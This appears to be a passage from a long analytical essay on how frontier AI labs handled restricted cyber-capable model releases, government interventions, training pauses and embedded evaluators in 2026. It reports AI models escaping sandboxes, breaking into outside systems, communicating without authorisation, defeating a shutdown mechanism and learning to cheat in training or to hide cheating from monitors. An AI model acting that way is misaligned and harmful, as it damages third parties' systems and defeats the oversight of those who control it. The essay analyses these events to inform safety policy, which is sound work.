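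Anthropic's lead was much shorter than Graham had predicted. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports. That gap is weak evidence that Mythos is better, because two equally good models, each with a 25 per cent chance of success, would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons.

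If Anthropic could have sold Mythos safely in February, it would have had about two months without a public rival of similar strength. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the public nearly seven weeks before Fable 5. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 faced strict safeguards, so its release did not give everyone all of its hacking abilities.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI introduced a scheme for vetting users, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, offered fewer restrictions to security workers who verified their identity. Invited teams could apply for even more permissive models.

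The main restricted releases of 2026 were:

| Date | Lab | What it restricted | Who could use it | Was the main model on general release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer refusals | Verified users and invited teams | Yes |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | No |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms and researchers | Yes |
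| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Approved partners | Yes, as Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | No, until 9 July |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Yes |

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, but Axios had reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finalising a product for a small group of users. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) clarified that this was a cybersecurity product, separate from OpenAI's next main model. Anthropic's announcement may have brought the launch forward by a few days. OpenAI could also have been reacting to reports about Mythos that appeared before the announcement.

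Altman dismissed Anthropic's restriction as fear-based marketing. At the end of April he said that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go only to "critical cyber defenders". This was a milder policy than Anthropic's, because anyone could already use GPT-5.5, though a TechCrunch article, *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, treated the two policies as the same. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the special version was meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to help with security work, not much more capable.

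The two companies disagreed about whether safeguards were good enough. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI judged its existing safeguards sufficient for the broad release of current models, and expected versions of them to be sufficient for more powerful models too. It also thought it wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. That would help small organisations that Anthropic had left out, but each extra account is another that a criminal might steal or obtain by deception.

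By June, Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements looked similar. Both labs offered the public a model with safeguards and approved users a more permissive one, and Anthropic was planning a scheme through which security organisations could apply for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the labs as converging. OpenAI had used this arrangement since February, so Anthropic may have been following it. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models with strong hacking abilities generally once it had better safeguards, so it may have adopted the arrangement without OpenAI's example.

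Google's restricted model came later and was smaller. Google had further trained a cheap, fast model to find and repair flaws, and said it would limit access to governments and trusted partners (Popa and Flynn, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, 2026). It gave no selection criteria and no date for a general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which governs access to its cybersecurity models, Google checks applicants' backgrounds and lets them share access only with their own security teams. Google could have taken the idea of restricting release from either rival, but by July it also had a strong reason to be careful about the government.

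### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials were already urging Anthropic in April not to give more organisations access to Mythos. The government may therefore have been partly responsible for the later weeks of the delay.

On 10 June, the day after Fable's release, Amodei published an essay calling for a law that would let the government block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable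 5*, 2026).

Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had alarmed officials with a report in which it claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix any flaws. The company said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

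The government treated similar models differently. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Officials did not block OpenAI's model, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) mentions reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's model was available only to vetted users, which might explain why officials worried more about Fable, but not why they banned Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted.

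That same week, on 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group because the government had asked for this, according to The Information. Two White House offices had made the request, and a source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began with about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

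General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI also had good reason to accept a voluntary request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic had then lost the use of both models for nearly three weeks.

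The government directly caused OpenAI's most restrictive release. Anthropic probably had an indirect influence, because it had briefed officials about Mythos, and they then judged other models against it. But OpenAI objected to the restriction and ended it as soon as it could. There is no sign that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to keep researchers or customers who admired Anthropic's caution.

Anthropic regained permission to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies in late June, and fully restored both models on 1 July. According to Bove, it promised to let officials test future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If officials adopt that scale, Anthropic will have helped write a standard that its rivals must meet.

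### Marketing and scarce computing power

Others besides Altman doubted Anthropic's motives. Business Insider's *Researchers Are Furious Over Anthropic’s Hidden AI Limits* (2026) describes a theory that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone.

There is some evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), against $50 for Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers for their use of it until there was enough capacity. But a lab that is only short of computing power can raise prices or limit usage. It doesn't need to choose customers for their role in protecting software, or offer them up to $100 million of free use. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic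 kept blocking hacking requests after it opened the model to the public.

The marketing theory is harder to reject, because a warning can be accurate and still be good publicity. The British tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but researchers at the security firm AISLE found that widely available models could already detect some of the flaws Mythos had found. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests scarcity made the model more desirable. Restricted access also let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from abilities they were unwilling to sell to everyone.

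Two independent observers thought caution was justified. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that other models would soon have similar abilities. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathised with people who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering, but after using Fable he could believe the slow release was warranted. He still asked why Anthropic had released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want.

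Anthropic responds to the first point that Fable's safeguards had removed most of the danger, and to the second that it wanted a legal process, not a sudden order. In his October exchange with Calvin, Amodei replied more broadly that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's costly decisions. Mowshowitz sees no "nefarious schemes" in these decisions, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The delay to Mythos could easily be one of those. Safety and limited capacity both favoured a small release in April, but only safety explains the blocks that remained in June.

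### Biological safeguards that rivals did not match

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also sent almost all questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with dangerous biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for weapons. He said competitors advertise looser rules.

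The block was a serious drawback for Anthropic's users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on a set of graduate-level science questions. When the weaker model answered the questions Fable refused, the score was 93 per cent, the second best of any model tested. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56 per cent and 94th place. Many other models could evidently answer questions that Anthropic had stopped Fable from answering.

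But the block also helped Anthropic to compete. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so the company chose a crude block to let everyone else have the model sooner. In August it cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. It still blocked requests in areas such as virology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use Fable for much of their work.

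OpenAI's own documents partly support Amodei's complaint. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for biologists, is "trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use the model and does not run automatic monitors that block dangerous answers as it writes them. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI watches for misuse afterwards.

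However, those rules apply to approved scientists, so Amodei's comparison is unfair if he sets them against Fable's rules for the public. OpenAI states that its widely available models have real-time blocking. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI already treated its recent main models as high-risk in biology and gave them extra safeguards. The benchmark results suggest that rivals' public safeguards were much narrower than Fable's when it launched, but not that they were missing. Some of the difference could be justified if Fable was better at dangerous biology than its competitors.

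Anthropic has been moving towards OpenAI's approach to approved scientists. Six days after OpenAI published the Rosalind system card, Anthropic announced plans to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals more permissive versions of its models. Six days is too short for Anthropic to have devised the plan in response to the card, and it was already vetting users for Mythos. But a drug company that can't use Fable for its work can apply to use Rosalind instead, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to approve more scientists quickly.

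## The training pauses of summer 2026

Limiting who can use a finished model does not prevent harm the model causes during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training after incidents of that kind. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed one 13 days later. Anthropic had probably stopped some training before OpenAI's announcement, although the order of the disclosures made it look as if the two companies had reversed their usual roles.

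### The July incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models had hacked four other services. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into systems at three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the tests connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

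Both companies had missed earlier signs. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Amodei about the incidents, pointed out that the earliest one at Anthropic happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. An OpenAI team saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it.

### When each lab stopped

Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a model can pass a task by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere and to behave badly in other ways. Many of the tasks also let the model run programs and use other tools, which can give it a chance to act on that behaviour during training.

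Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. The pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI was still holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

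Anthropic paused a narrower part of its training, but probably for longer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, reports that the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises its tasks, for several weeks in the training of unreleased models. It had also paused outside organisations' hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

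Anthropic did not say when its pause began, but it was very probably before OpenAI's announcement, because the two announcements were only 13 days apart and Anthropic's pause lasted "several weeks". If that means at least three, and most training had resumed by 31 August, the pause began by 10 August. It is unlikely to have begun before 23 July, when Anthropic started to review its tests. OpenAI's two-week pause began in much the same period, so it is not known which lab stopped training first.

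| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own tests |
| 28 July | Employees of several labs publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| By 4 August | OpenAI's two-week pause has begun |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra may have critical hacking abilities |
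| By about 10 August | Anthropic's pause has probably begun |
| 14 August | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its pause, which is already over |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its pause, which is mostly over |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses again |

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report. The statement is awkward because, based on the dates above, part of the company's reinforcement learning was still stopped that day or had only just restarted.

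The two positions don't quite contradict each other. The report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later told Axios that it had paused some environments to gain time to install monitoring and strengthen its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had not completely stopped work on its most capable models. But when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Readers would have assumed from this that Anthropic had paused nothing, and Axios wrote at the time that only OpenAI was pausing work.

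This mattered because people were drawing conclusions about the race. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), one analyst said that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it did not commit to an internal pause. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) suggested that Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, that its models might be less capable, or that it might be seeing warning signs it had not discussed. He did not suggest that Anthropic might have paused already. As with Claude in 2022, Anthropic's restraint could not reassure a rival that did not know about it. OpenAI's two-week pause could not reassure rivals while it lasted either, because OpenAI announced it only after it had ended.

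Neither company published how much training time it lost. Altman said the pause would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' account of its August risk report. It was using Model 2 heavily in-house. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

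### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

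The letter's signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary. So the signatories' main demand was for governments to make a joint slowdown possible, which a lab could support without stopping any of its own training. Amodei returned to the subject in an essay that September.

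The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list, shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison gives 1,324 for the beginning of August.

Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected disapproval. They had little to fear from their companies' leaders. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. The next day Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After that, signing carried little risk for employees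 of either company, so the later signatures are weaker evidence of strong feeling than the first thousand.

### Imitation, incidents and staff pressure

Nolan's September report, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), presents OpenAI's pause as coming first. If Anthropic stopped training by about 10 August, it cannot have been responding to OpenAI's announcement on the 18th. Researchers at the two companies know one another, so Anthropic might have heard about OpenAI's pause privately, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

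OpenAI did influence Anthropic at an earlier stage. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted its own investigation, which began two days later. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. Anthropic paused because of what the investigation found, so without OpenAI's disclosure it would have had much less reason to stop any training in August.

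OpenAI's announcement may also have affected when Anthropic told the public. During the 13 days between the announcements, Heath asked in print what would make Anthropic slow down, and Anthropic answered a first set of questions from Casar. Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway, since its announcement described a month of changes. In a letter on 2 September, Casar used OpenAI's caution to put more pressure on Anthropic. He noted that OpenAI had put its largest training run on hold and published a full technical report, and asked whether Anthropic would pause comparable runs until METR had finished reviewing its incidents. The letter came too late to have caused Anthropic's pause.

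The incidents explain the pauses better than imitation does. Each lab stopped the kinds of tests and training it had reason to distrust. OpenAI, whose models had escaped from a sealed environment, stopped more than Anthropic, whose models had used an internet connection left open by mistake. OpenAI also had a reason beyond what happened in July. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

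A lab in that position may gain by pausing whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe, who described OpenAI as a "rational microeconomic actor" that did not want to train models that were breaking out of their containers and exposing it to lawsuits. As an invented example, suppose a two-week pause costs a lab $300 million and another break-in would cost it $3 billion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. Rivals affect this calculation only by changing the cost of delay. If customers are likely to defect to a competitor that keeps training, raising the cost of the pause to $600 million, the reduction has to exceed 20 points. A sufficiently alarming incident can therefore make a lab pause even in a race.

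Mowshowitz largely accepts this explanation and still gives OpenAI some credit, because a company has to be willing to pause when it has little to lose before it will pause when it has a lot to lose. Altman presented the decision as a matter of principle. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces his statement that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A commenter there pointed instead to OpenAI's weaker finances. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui reports. But its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI was trying to save money.

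The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents, because the incidents alarmed the staff too. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. She cites Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". He also hoped that next time the labs would act before "any absurd loss of control events", so he evidently thought the incidents had forced the labs to act. OpenAI's first halt came immediately after the break-in and before the letter. The letter could have influenced the two-week pause, though Pachocki, who signed it, was one of OpenAI's most senior research leaders.

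Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Freedman's argument resembles the claim that OpenAI must match Anthropic to keep its researchers, but it does not mention Anthropic, which had not announced a pause when OpenAI announced its own. Freedman does not work at OpenAI, and Axios reports no resignation letters or survey to support his prediction.

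Employees of Google and Meta also signed the letter, yet on 2 September Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause. If the letter alone had been enough to stop training, Google and Meta should have stopped some too. They may have done so quietly, as Anthropic did at first. But the two labs publicly known to have paused were the two whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the letter probably did more to make their pauses respectable than to cause them.

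### How the new safeguards compare

The two companies announced safeguards for similar problems but made different choices about speed and coverage:

| | OpenAI, 18 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Response to dangerous activity | Alert staff, who decide whether to pause it | Block the action, end the task and alert a person |
| What the monitoring covers | Training and tool-using tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; all use of Astra with tools | Tests and higher-risk training environments, with later checks on most other internal use of agents |
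| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes; no single failure should open a route to the internet | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk hacking tests |
| Rules for outside testers | None announced | No internet by default, checks before each test, live monitoring |
| Outside review of the incidents | METR and Redwood Research | METR |

OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block an action before it happens, but it can only block what it recognises.

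Monitoring during training can also teach a model to hide its cheating instead of giving it up. Suppose a model tries to cheat 100 times, and a monitor catches 90 attempts and removes them from the training data. The remaining ten escaped the monitor and may all have earned a reward, so training can reinforce cheating that the monitor misses. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training to avoid encouraging this. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the same concern about OpenAI's system. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful but still had many details to work out.

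Anthropic had begun some of its improvements before July. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Anthropic did not describe these steps until 31 August, so OpenAI could not have copied them from the announcement. Anthropic admits that it neglected tests during this work, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where its models caused the July incidents.

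Each lab could learn from what the other disclosed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on OpenAI's published details of the Hugging Face break-in. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It did so more than it had before the extra training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models did. This supports Anthropic's view that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, though the company does not think they were the only cause of either lab's incidents.

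Anthropic's choice of METR also came after OpenAI's, but METR was an obvious candidate. The terms look demanding. According to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, METR will have wide access to test records for an initial eight weeks, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic reduced outside scrutiny elsewhere by not giving the UK AI Security Institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but an outside tester might have found problems that the simulations missed.

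### OpenAI's second pause and its November rules

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not only ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI had to make another such decision within weeks, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting it down also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

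During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". A pause under such a rule would last until the evidence was good enough. Helen Toner had made much the same argument in August, saying that pacing meant allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

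OpenAI then rebuilt its training systems to work offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened systems and reach the internet, which gave OpenAI a chance to close those routes before a model in training could use them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets rules for research, use by its own staff and release to the public, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models are trained without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞,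 2026). That figure excludes the time it takes somebody to notice a problem. Even so, automatic stops are a clear advance on August, when OpenAI's staff could spend half an hour deciding whether an alert was real.

Anthropic already had versions of some of these measures. Its classifier could end a test without waiting for a person, and by August the company was reviewing models before its staff used them widely. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls. He also notes that this review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, so it was less than a full safety case. OpenAI may have taken the idea of an internal review from Anthropic's report, but its own failures in July and September were reason enough to adopt one.

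No rival appears to have matched the rest of OpenAI's rules by early December, by publishing a time limit for halting a model or making safety documentation a condition of further training. Seventeen days is too short to conclude that none will. The September pause is a better guide to how much OpenAI's caution influences its competitors, because this time the escape happened only at OpenAI. No other lab is known to have stopped training in response.

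## Attempts to slow down together

A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. In the autumn of 2026 the leading labs tried to ease this pressure through some form of agreement. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their training progress that labs rarely share. In early December the two companies were still discussing what to measure for a shared limit on development.

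### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that labs should improve their models more slowly. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones involved, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought every lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

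Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous AI would behave. By 2026 the models could do both, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

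1. Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

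Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other labs. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This was a sensible start because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check it. It was also the only step Anthropic could take without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic probably gave up little by taking it, compared with holding back a model.

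### Four chief executives in nine hours

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay on the day it came out. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published it at 10 a.m. in Washington, and an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

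Musk's endorsement surprised many people. He had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but according to Berkowitz he had pointedly not joined industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But endorsing the essay committed his company to nothing, and a lab trying to catch up gains if the leaders slow down. Altman's support was less surprising. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and Altman had helped shape the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter. He had also told Fortune the day before that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He had made that decision, which was far more expensive than a post on X, before the essay appeared.

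All four companies were also under the same political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. This pressure explains the speed of the endorsements better than the essay's persuasiveness does, although the essay gave the other three companies something to endorse.

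David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the essay was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. It was a reasonable test, whatever his motive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Amodei and Hassabis had suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

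### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to keep its promise within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

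METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

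How much that power weakens the arrangement depends on what Anthropic redacts. It wants to withhold information that could help malicious actors, along with commercial secrets such as details of its computing power and training. Outsiders would need those details to judge for themselves whether a lab was slowing down. The evaluators can see them and publish a conclusion, so the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

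Evaluators working inside a company can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A badly aligned model might do its worst damage while only the lab's own staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

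Independence may be harder to arrange than access. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it. A non-profit such as METR meets these criteria better than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI and is now investing alongside the lab it will examine. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it.

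Other labs had also let METR look at sensitive material. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but that review covered one incident, while Amodei was asking for continuous access. The six companies that met at the White House on 29 September promised more than a one-off review but less than continuous access.

### The White House accord

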